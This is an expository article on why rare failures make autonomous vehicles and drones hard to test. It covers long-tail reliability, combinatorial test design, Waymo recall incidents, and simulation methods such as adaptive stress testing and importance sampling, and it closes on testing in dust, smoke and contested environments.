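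In 100,000 hours of flight, drone B's engineers repair ten times as many faults as drone A's, but drone B becomes hardly more reliable. Removing 99 per cent of its failures would take about 46 million hours of flight. Drone B has what engineers call a long tail, a very large number of unusual situations that are each rare, though meeting one of them is not.

A real vehicle probably has both common and rare hazards. If half of a drone's failures came from five common hazards and half from 5,000 rare ones, repairs would cut its failure rate from one in 1,000 hours to about one in 2,000 over the first 50,000 hours, and then the rate would barely change. The early improvement would look like steady progress towards safety. This is one explanation for why Littlewood and Strigini found that each repair to their command and control system improved reliability less than the one before.

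### Faults that appear exactly once

Testers cannot use the formula directly because it requires the rate of every hazard, including those that nobody has discovered. But they can estimate its result from their own records with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Applied to failures, the method divides the number of hazards that have appeared exactly once by the hours of testing, which gives roughly the rate of failures from hazards that have not yet appeared.

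The probability that a hazard with rate r appears exactly once in T hours is rTe^(−rT). Adding this up over all the hazards gives the expected number that appear exactly once, which equals T times R(T), so dividing the observed count by T estimates R(T). If drone B flew 100,000 hours without repairs, about 99 of its hazards would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 99 failures in 100,000 hours, which is correct. Drone A's hazards would each appear about ten times, and almost certainly none would appear exactly once.

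Suppose a new drone has 12 failures in 2,000 hours of testing. Three faults caused eight of them, and four other faults caused one each. The Good-Turing estimate of the failure rate from undiscovered faults is based on the number of faults seen only once, which gives four failures per 2,000 hours. Even if engineers repaired all seven known faults, they should expect about one failure every 500 hours from faults they had not yet discovered.

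The method's result depends on how testers record failures. If engineers repair each fault as soon as it appears, it can't recur, and every fault looks rare. Drone A would show ten faults seen once in 100,000 hours, which suggests a remaining rate of one failure in 10,000 hours when the true rate is one in 22 million. Engineers can avoid this error by running the old software on later recordings to see whether the fault would have recurred. They also have to decide which failures count as the same fault, and broader categories produce fewer single cases and so a lower estimate. Because the number of single cases is usually small, chance affects it heavily, and a count of four could easily have been two or eight. Even so, many failures that each happened once are a bad sign, even if the total looks good.

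### Trillions of combinations

Many rare failures happen only when several ordinary conditions coincide. The Department of Defense lists what can vary around an autonomous vehicle: temperature, rain, wind, sun angle, vegetation, surface, obstacles, wildlife, bystanders, friendly units and the actions of an enemy. It estimates that varying the numbers, distances and timings of these gives possible situations "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations".

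Twenty factors with only four settings each make 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At one test a second, running them all would take about 35,000 years.

Test designers reduce the number of tests by covering combinations of a few factors at a time. Suppose the factors are day or night, dry or wet, and empty or busy airspace, which make eight cases. A pairwise design, which includes every pair of settings, needs only four tests: day, dry and empty; day, wet and busy; night, dry and busy; and night, wet and empty. Twenty factors with four settings each have 3,040 pairs of settings, but each test contains 190 of them, so a computer can fit them all into a few dozen tests. A three-way design, which includes every combination of three settings, has 72,960 to cover and needs a few hundred tests. Such designs are popular because many software failures depend on only one or two settings.

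The pairwise design in the four-test example includes no test that combines night, wet conditions and busy airspace. The more conditions a failure needs, the more combinations such a design can miss. Any five of the twenty factors have 1,024 combinations, and a design with 300 tests can include at most 300 of them. Running each combination once can also miss a failure that is partly a matter of chance. If a combination causes a failure one time in a hundred, a single run has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Covering every pair of conditions therefore shows that the tests were varied, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that coverage.

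A test design can only combine factors that somebody has listed. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that on faster roads its cars might slow for an impassable flooded lane without stopping (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). That failure needs only deep water and a high speed limit, so a pairwise design that listed both would have included the combination. The test would also have had to judge the car's whole response, because the car would have passed a test of water detection alone. The recall covered systems in production since March 2022.

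A failure can also depend on the order of events, which a table of test settings does not record. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, crossing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer. When they cleared, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. Its software had recognised the command but did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Separate tests with a visible officer and a hidden one could both have gone well, because the failure required the officer to be visible first and then hidden. Waymo has identified only one collision from this cause.

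Software engineers sometimes use a different measure, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. The Department of Defense warns that this measure does not necessarily show whether the whole vehicle was tested adequately. A line of code that works correctly in a test on a clear road can still fail on a flooded one.

### Small changes, different behavior

Testers try only some speeds and distances and assume that the cases in between will turn out similarly. That assumption is reasonable for a wing or a brake because physics links one case to the next. The Department of Defense points out that machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs. A trained classifier can put two images that look the same to a person into different categories. Passing tests at 30 and 50 metres is therefore weaker evidence that the system will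 work at 40 metres.

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues looked at two assumptions of this kind. They call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies that it will pass easier ones. An irrational autopilot might brake for a car that pulls out close in front, yet try to squeeze past and crash when the same car pulls out a little further away. They call an autopilot determinate if completing a manoeuvre implies that it could also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy these properties.

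If that result holds more widely, it undermines the usual reason for testing at the limits. Engineers put a vehicle through the hardest cases because one that passes them is supposed to handle milder cases too. Without rationality, each test mainly shows how the vehicle performs in that one case, and there are trillions of cases to test. Li and colleagues worked with open autopilots under normal operating conditions, so commercial or military software could do better, but its developers would have to show that.

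Some passes are uninformative simply because the vehicle had no opportunity to do the wrong thing. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a speed that lets it through without slowing. A careful car and a reckless one would both pass this test. A long record of uneventful driving contains many such cases.

Learned components also limit the reliability anyone can expect from the whole vehicle. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) considers failure rates of around one in 100 million hours impossible to achieve with current AI components. This is an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a measurement. The illustrative drone target of one mishap in 100,000 hours is a thousand times less strict than that rate.

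The best-known example of unstable perception is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An experimental Uber car hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, while the car's safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her past movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

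The Uber car was on its second lap of an established test route that evening. Driving the route repeatedly had shown how the car handled the road, but very little about how it would handle a person with a bicycle in the middle of it in the dark. Each of these conditions was ordinary and probably occurred somewhere in the test programme.

### The curse of rarity

The long tail refers to the many kinds of rare event. The rarity of each one is a separate difficulty, which Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two researchers on automated driving, named the "curse of rarity". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that, because of this rarity, testing by driving alone would take billions of miles, which they consider impractical even in simulation.

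Rarity affects a vehicle's training as well as its testing. Suppose one encounter in a million involves a person lying in the road, and developers train a network on 10 million recorded encounters, ten of which are such cases. If the network gets all ten wrong and everything else right, it still scores 99.9999 per cent, so ordinary training does little to correct those errors. Developers then test the network on a separate set of a million encounters, which contains one such case on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The test therefore has the fewest examples of the situations the network handles worst. Developers can stage or simulate more examples, but only of dangers they have already thought of.

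One such event occurred in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, so the rule could have passed thousands of tests involving ordinary collisions without revealing the danger to somebody under the car.

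Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, before the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove five million miles would have a 61 to 95 per cent chance of having no such collision.

Liu and colleagues cite research which found that over 90 per cent of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, and they conclude that testers should check basic competence in everyday traffic as well as extreme cases. That is sound advice, but the figure does not show that unusual conditions are safe, because cars spend most of their time in ordinary ones. If 99 per cent of miles were driven in ordinary conditions and 90 per cent of crashes happened there, crashes per mile would still be about 11 times as frequent in unusual conditions. The finding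 also fits what Li and colleagues saw, since an inconsistent autopilot can fail rarely in common situations.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off, and the company reported minor injuries. The regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the young pedestrians nearby. Children near a school at that hour are a normal part of city driving, so if investigators find a fault, neither the long tail nor the curse of rarity will explain it well.

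### When the conditions of use change

Distribution shift is a difference between a vehicle's test conditions and its operating conditions. If only the proportions of those conditions differ, analysts can correct for the shift. For example, they can measure failure rates separately for day and night, then reweight them for a fleet that flies mostly at night. But they can't do this if the tests included no night flying, because they have no failure rate for it.

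Waymo's experience on freeways shows that failures can persist through several repairs after a system moves to new conditions. The company began offering freeway rides in 2025, after years of driving mostly on slower streets. It described the first problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

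Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June. The cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Tiền Phong reports that the last three came after Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November to keep them away from such closures. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" and noting that Waymo had already taken corrective action after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other cities.

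"Construction zone" evidently covered many situations. A closed ramp with a sign, a line of cones with gaps, and a police car slowing traffic produce different sensor readings and call for different responses. Each repair dealt with the forms that had already appeared. A category that a test plan lists as a single item can contain many rare variants, and a tester who ticks off "construction zones" after a few successful runs has learned only about the situations in those runs.

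The incidents also clustered. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on the same day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, those behind it are likely to do the same. A drone squadron would have the same weakness. Statistically, these 13 incidents may amount to only two or three independent events.

Rare failures can also escape testing when conditions change across a whole city at once. CBS News lists a power cut in San Francisco, during which Waymo cars shut down, and disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. One dark traffic light is a routine problem for a robotaxi, but a blackout darkens many at once, changes how everyone else drives and affects the whole fleet at the same time. Tests that included many single dark lights would not have reproduced these combined effects.

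None of these failures appear in the usual safety statistics. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so they add nothing to its crash rate. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) includes an analysis of federal data that found the company's crashes per million miles were falling. Waymo claims its vehicles have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both can be true while new kinds of failure keep appearing, because common crashes largely determine the average.

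After both the flood and the freeway incidents, Waymo immediately restricted where and when its cars could drive. This is often the quickest way to limit a vehicle to conditions in which there is evidence that it is safe, but it requires knowing in advance where the dangerous conditions will be. Weather forecasts and maps of planned roadworks can provide that information for civilian cars, but an armed force will rarely have similar information about an enemy's plans.

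### Updates that change the vehicle

Shift can also come from a software update, and even a small change can matter, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. On 20 August Waymo issued a new release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

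Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting properly behind or opposite a school bus was in the way, and the older feature then made the car drive on. The older feature had not caused this behavior before, and the new prediction method was presumably an improvement in most traffic. Because the failure required both, the 100 million miles driven before the release provided no evidence about it.

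Police or school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to this fault, and no collisions resulted. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair in mid-November, or roughly 1.5 million miles per citation. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. At the cited rate, a 100,000-mile road test of the new release would have had about a 94 per cent chance of missing the fault, and a million-mile test about an even chance. A test during the summer holidays would have been even more likely to miss it, because few school buses run then. A short set of trials with a parked school bus would have been a far better use of the time, if the engineers had suspected that a change to prediction could affect how the cars behaved around one.

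Frequent software releases limit how much road experience can reveal about any one version. If a company with Waymo's mileage replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. A fault that appears once in 100 million miles would have an 85 per cent chance of going unnoticed for as long as a version was in use. It might then remain in the next version, disappear by accident or become more frequent.

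The repair was imperfect. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025, but CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that, according to a spokesperson for the school district in Austin, Texas, Waymo received a twentieth citation there after reporting the fault fixed. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

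At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November software repair could not have prevented a person's wrong answer. A team that counts "passes a stopped school bus" as one fault will therefore think it has removed the hazard when it has fixed only one of its causes. The formula for the long tail assumes perfect repairs, so on this evidence it overstates how much repairs improve safety.

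A large fleet can check a repair quickly. If a fault produces one citation in 1.5 million miles, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen after about 4.5 million miles without one, a distance Waymo's cars cover in a little over two weeks. Ten drones that fly a combined 3,000 hours a year would need a year to confirm the repair of a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours, and ten years for one that appears once in 10,000.

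## Can simulation and targeted search find rare failures faster?

Ten drones that need a year to fly 3,000 hours can do so much sooner in a simulator, where crashes destroy no aircraft. But a drone that fails once in a million flights still needs about a million simulated flights, on average, to fail once. Engineers therefore steer simulations towards conditions likely to cause failures. They do this either to find and repair failures or to estimate how often failures will happen in service, two purposes that people often confuse.

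A steered simulation is designed to make failures more likely than they would be in real use. If a drone crashes in nine runs out of ten, engineers have plenty of crashes to study, but 90 per cent is not the drone's real crash rate. To calculate the real rate, they have to know exactly how much the simulation changed the odds and correct for it.

### Adaptive stress testing

An ordinary (Monte Carlo) simulation draws gusts, sensor errors and other pilots' actions at random, with realistic probabilities. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a learning algorithm to choose the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this method to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it.

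Engineers first define the failure in terms that a simulator can check. For ACAS X, the failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The engineers then list possible disturbances and assign them probabilities. At each time step of a simulated encounter, the algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a change in the other aircraft's climb, and the simulator moves both aircraft forward. The algorithm receives a score for each encounter and learns over many encounters which choices score well.

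A near-collision adds a fixed bonus to the score. An encounter that ends safely subtracts the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so the score can guide the algorithm towards closer encounters before it has found a failure. Each disturbance also adds the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely accidents score higher. For example, suppose one path to a collision needs three disturbances with a chance of 1 in 100 each, and another needs four with a chance of 1 in 10 each. The disturbances add −13.8 to the first path's score and −9.2 to the second's, so the second path, which is 100 times as likely, scores higher.

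Without that part of the score, the search would return absurd accidents. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no autopilot could prevent.

The method can test software whose inner workings are hidden. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a finished program and could not see its internal state. Their algorithm controlled only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers could replay every failure. The algorithm built a tree of seed choices and spent most of its runs on the promising branches, but still tried neglected ones. The team searched two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters and reported the most likely near-collisions to the developers.

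They also built a version that compares a new program with an old one. It runs both in parallel and rewards disturbances that make only the new one fail. This is useful for testing software updates, which can introduce faults like the one that made Waymo's cars pass school buses in 2025. The search could have caught that fault only if the simulator contained school buses.

The vehicle may still have failures even if a search finds none. Only formal proof can rule them out, but it works on models much simpler than a whole vehicle.

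### Collisions in a commercial truck's software

Researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods on simple academic driving software, which fails easily. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on the planning software of a commercial autonomous truck. Torc Robotics, a trucking company, helped fund the work and employed three of the nine authors.

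In the simulated test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while the search algorithm added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. For a vehicle 100 metres ahead, the errors had a standard deviation of about 3 metres along the road. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that collisions happen in fewer than about one in 670 runs of this scenario. A standard academic driver model collided in 40 per cent of ordinary runs.

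After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs. The other method used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate sequences of position errors. It kept the 30 per cent that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, retrained the model on those and repeated the process. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs.

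Those nine may be more useful than the hundreds from adaptive stress testing, because they were more varied and required errors that were much more likely to occur. The stress test kept finding close variations on the same accident, a weakness known as mode collapse. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and attributed the other five to the planner. They also reduced 300 collisions from the stress test to three typical patterns of error, which an engineer can work on more easily than 300 separate crashes. These patterns caused collisions again in the same scenario and in similar ones.

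The search was sensitive to its settings. When the team raised the learning rate, which controls how strongly each result changes the algorithm's behavior, from 0.0003 to 0.001, collisions fell from 96 per cent of runs to 3 per cent, even though the truck's software was the same. A developer who reports that a search found few failures should therefore show that it can find known ones, for example by deliberately adding faults to the software first.

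### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

A search algorithm with too few constraints on the scenarios it generates will find crashes that are not the vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for failing an autopilot on a test that required more braking than the vehicle was capable of. They found that most methods for generating critical tests do not account for such limits.

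Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, counted a collision against the software only if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. When they used the driver model in a United Nations driving regulation, 88.7 per cent of the collisions from their own scenario generator counted against the software, about twice the share for the best of three other generators. Most of the collisions from those three generators were therefore poor evidence of a defect.

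The result depends on how good the imaginary driver is. Two other driver models gave shares of 79.7 and 97.1 per cent. Under the UN model, the share fell to 57.5 per cent at roundabouts. Testers of a military drone would need a similar standard, because a simulated interceptor that is fast enough and close enough can hit any drone.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a drone fails in one simulated flight in a million. If ordinary simulation is used to estimate this failure rate, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million flights.

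Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. If p(x) is the real probability of the events in run x, and q(x) is their probability in the altered simulation, the weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Testers add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs, n:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the failed runs

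For example, another aircraft might turn towards the drone in one in 1,000 real encounters, while the simulator makes it turn in half of all runs. A run with the turn gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the simulator changes the probabilities of several events in a run, the run's weight is the product of their weights.

Suppose the altered simulation makes the drone fail in a tenth of runs, 100,000 times the true rate, and every failure has a weight of 1/100,000. The estimated failure rate is then 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, which is correct. The relative error after n runs is the square root of 0.9/(0.1n), so reducing it to 10 per cent takes only 900 runs. In practice the weights vary from run to run, and a few heavily weighted failures can dominate the total, so testers need more than 900 runs.

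The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the drone also fails in four flights in a million because its radio link drops during a tight turn, which brings its true failure rate to five in a million. If the altered simulation concentrates on other aircraft and never drops the link, 900 runs will still give an estimate of about one in a million, with a calculated error of 10 per cent. That estimate is a fifth of the true rate, and the results contain no sign of the missed failures.

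The estimate is correct on average only if the altered simulation can produce every event that could lead to a failure. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) meets this condition by drawing a fixed share of runs from unaltered conditions. With enough runs, such a test will reach every kind of failure.

Ordinary runs make the method correct in theory, given enough runs, but a short test will still usually give a falsely low answer if the engineers have overlooked a kind of failure. If a tenth of the drone's runs were ordinary, the link failure would appear about once in 2.5 million runs, so a test of 900 would almost certainly miss it. If it did appear, it would have a weight of 10, and the estimate would jump to about 1 in 90, more than 2,000 times too high.

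### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. Engineers might simulate 1,000 ordinary encounters between a drone and another aircraft and pick out the 100 with the smallest miss distances. They then make small random changes to those 100, taking into account how likely each encounter is in reality, and keep only encounters at least as close as the widest miss among the 100, until they have 1,000 again. They pick the closest tenth of these and repeat. If a tenth of the encounters in the sixth stage are collisions, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, after about 5,500 runs. The relative error would be at least 23 per cent, and larger in practice because the altered runs resemble one another.

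The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. Miss distance works for collisions, but there may be no such measure for misidentifying a target. The first stage can also discard the early steps of an unusual accident because they look harmless, which again makes the estimate too low.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Importance sampling is harder in heavy traffic, where many vehicles make choices several times a second and almost none of those choices matter. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the best-known advance on this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The rest of the traffic drove as people do in recorded data. To get around the curse of rarity, they removed every moment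 when no crash was about to happen from the network's training data, which in one comparison eliminated 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

Their basic experiment simulated an autonomous car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 runs in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. To reach a 30 per cent margin of error, the team needed 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

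The agreement is convincing because Feng and colleagues ran more than 200 million ordinary tests for comparison. Those tests also showed that one version of the method failed. When the network trained on traffic it was already controlling, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting test gave a crash rate that was too low. For a vehicle that fails once in 100 billion runs, nobody could run enough ordinary tests to reveal this mistake.

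The team then put a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same margin, compared with an estimated 20 million or more in ordinary traffic. The experiments varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so the results don't cover failures in rain or fog.

### The 2026 assessment of Autoware

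Some of the same researchers turned the method into a two-part safety test for any self-driving car. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues reported results for Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The first part, which resembles a driving test, checked 14 skills with 33 to 99 simulated cases each. The team ran every case three times and counted a single collision as a failure. Autoware passed six skills, including stopping at traffic lights. It collided in 79 per cent of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

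In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in traffic trained to challenge it. Its estimated crash rate was about one crash per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had written a test for. At one small roundabout, the car stopped and stayed there if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the team reported it.

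These results show that the test finds faults, but they are weak evidence that it can measure rare ones. The vehicle crashed on average once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The method helps most when a vehicle rarely crashes, and such a vehicle would also be a more demanding test of the method's accuracy.

The 95 per cent confidence that Liu and colleagues attach to a passed skill also depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case would pass similar ones. The autopilots that Li and colleagues tested were inconsistent, which gives reason to doubt this assumption.

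The trained traffic is biased towards situations that would endanger a human driver, because it uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test to identify dangerous manoeuvres. It may therefore add few tests of situations that a person would handle easily but an autopilot would not, as when the Cruise car tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath. Yang and colleagues try to reduce this bias by correcting the model with each new result from the real system, so that the test gradually adapts to that system's weaknesses.

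### How far to trust the simulator

Weighting corrects for the probabilities that engineers changed on purpose, but not for errors in the simulator's original probabilities. If radio links drop ten times as often over a real coast as in the simulator, the estimated rate of link failures will be about ten times too low, no matter how many simulations the engineers run.

Sensors are especially hard to simulate. In the Autoware test, Liu and colleagues bypassed the car's perception software and gave the planner the true position of every object. The crash rate therefore includes crashes caused by planning errors but not by perception errors. The test could not have revealed a fault like the one in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, where the software kept reclassifying her.

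Warner and colleagues did include sensor errors, but their errors followed a bell curve centred on the true position, while real sensor errors are often lopsided. They treated the curve as the worst that a safety specification would allow and reasoned that a truck whose sensors met the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This reasoning assumes that smaller errors are always less dangerous, which is doubtful for an inconsistent planner. It also does not cover a sensor that misses a vehicle altogether. They did not compare their simulator with a real truck.

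Simulated people also have to make realistic mistakes. The simulated human drivers in the Autoware test crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records, and the mix of crash types also matched closely. But the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error, such as not noticing a neighbouring car, until the crashes match real statistics, so the close agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. A better check would be to predict crashes in a city whose records weren't used for tuning. Even that would provide little evidence of how people drive around an autonomous car, which they may treat differently from one with a human driver.

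Engineers can check a simulator against real runs by feeding it the wind, commands and traffic from a recorded trip and comparing the simulated path with the real one. They can also try to reproduce simulated failures with a real vehicle. Liu and colleagues ran a real car, driven by Autoware, among virtual vehicles on their test track and saw crashes like those in the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light and the real car braked too late. They bypassed perception again, so the test checked the planning software and the car's handling but not its sensors.

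Real runs can confirm a simulation's predictions about routine behavior, such as stopping distances or the range at which a radar detects a truck. But directly confirming a predicted failure rate of one in a million would take all the real driving or flying that the simulation was meant to replace.

### Real aircraft and simulated enemies

Armed forces also test real and simulated vehicles together, which they call live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people and equipment, "virtual" means real people operating simulators, and "constructive" means simulated people and equipment. An autonomous drone in real flight counts as live, even with nobody at the controls.

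The US Navy combined real and simulated aircraft in a test of autonomous flight on 11 December 2025, at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. According to Southern Maryland News Net, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two real BQM-177As, uncrewed jets that the Navy normally uses as targets. A virtual F/A-18 fighter directed them to defend set patrol areas, and they responded as their mission required when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. A Navy official said it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. A trial in August had checked basic flight control.

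This kind of test exposes the software to real engines, weather and radio delays without risking a collision with the enemy aircraft. Testers can also repeat the same attack for as long as they have fuel. But a drone's radar and cameras cannot detect an aircraft that exists only in a computer, so testers must supply its position as data. As with Autoware, the test therefore does not test the drone's perception.

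One successful event also gives testers almost no information about a failure rate. Feng and colleagues estimated a very low crash rate from fewer than 160 track runs with a real car by steering virtual traffic. The same approach might help testers learn more from each flight of a combat drone, but they would need to know how often an enemy would make each possible move.

### Gaps in ranges and threat models

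The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports that much of what such tests need is missing. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources*, which covers fiscal year 2025, describes test ranges whose airspace is far too small for the reach of current American and enemy weapons. The ranges also need more jammers, radar emitters and stand-ins for enemy equipment to reproduce the crowded radio signals of a modern battle. The BQM-177, in its usual role as a target, needs better electronic warfare equipment to imitate some threats, and the Navy is working on this.

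Simulation is meant to fill these gaps, but DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States can build validated, detailed models of those weapons. For recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes, intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for operational testing. The office wants the Pentagon to invest in a credible "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, where testers could run a vehicle's real software and hardware against simulated conditions. It also plans to study how recent cuts to the test workforce have affected the Pentagon's expertise.

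Better models would help engineers find more faults, since even a rough model of an enemy can expose a real error in a drone's software. But estimating a failure rate requires more data. For a single skill in the Autoware test, responding to a car that cuts in, Liu and colleagues could draw on 11,701 recorded examples from human drivers. Nobody has a comparable record of enemy pilots attacking autonomous drones, and an enemy can change tactics once the drones appear. Any simulated failure rate for combat therefore depends heavily on guesses about what the enemy will do.

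## What changes when the environment is hostile or degraded?

A degraded environment weakens a vehicle's sensing, navigation or communication, whatever the cause. In a contested environment, an enemy does this on purpose or attacks the vehicle. Dust and jamming can cause the same failure, but an enemy tries to time the jamming to do the most harm, so test results are a poorer guide to combat than to bad weather.

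### Dust, smoke and mist

Many autonomous ground vehicles detect obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Airborne dust also reflects the pulses. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted the Autoware driving software to large dump trucks (*Autoware in Construction*, 2026). A single pulse can produce several echoes, of which the lidar reports one. When it reported the strongest, a nearby dust cloud filled the image, and the software could mistake the dust for a solid obstacle and stop the truck unnecessarily. Reporting the farthest echo instead showed more of the ground and the objects behind the dust.

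Otsuki and colleagues also had the software discard faint echoes, because dust reflects weakly. The traffic cones and the mannequin in their test reflected strongly enough to pass this filter. A person in dark, muddy clothing might not, so a military user would have to test that case separately. Different lidar models report brightness on different scales, so each needs its own threshold.

Smoke can ruin a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Without satellite signals, a robot can track its movement by comparing successive lidar scans. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, drove a ground robot through tunnels filled with dense artificial smoke. On one route, the lidar kept supplying data, but its quality fell and the position estimate drifted. On another, the lidar updates stopped, leaving the robot with an outdated position estimate. Their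 software switched to radar in both cases. It treated the lidar as unavailable after 1.5 seconds without a new scan and used a neural network, trained only on scans taken in clear air, to recognise abnormal scans.

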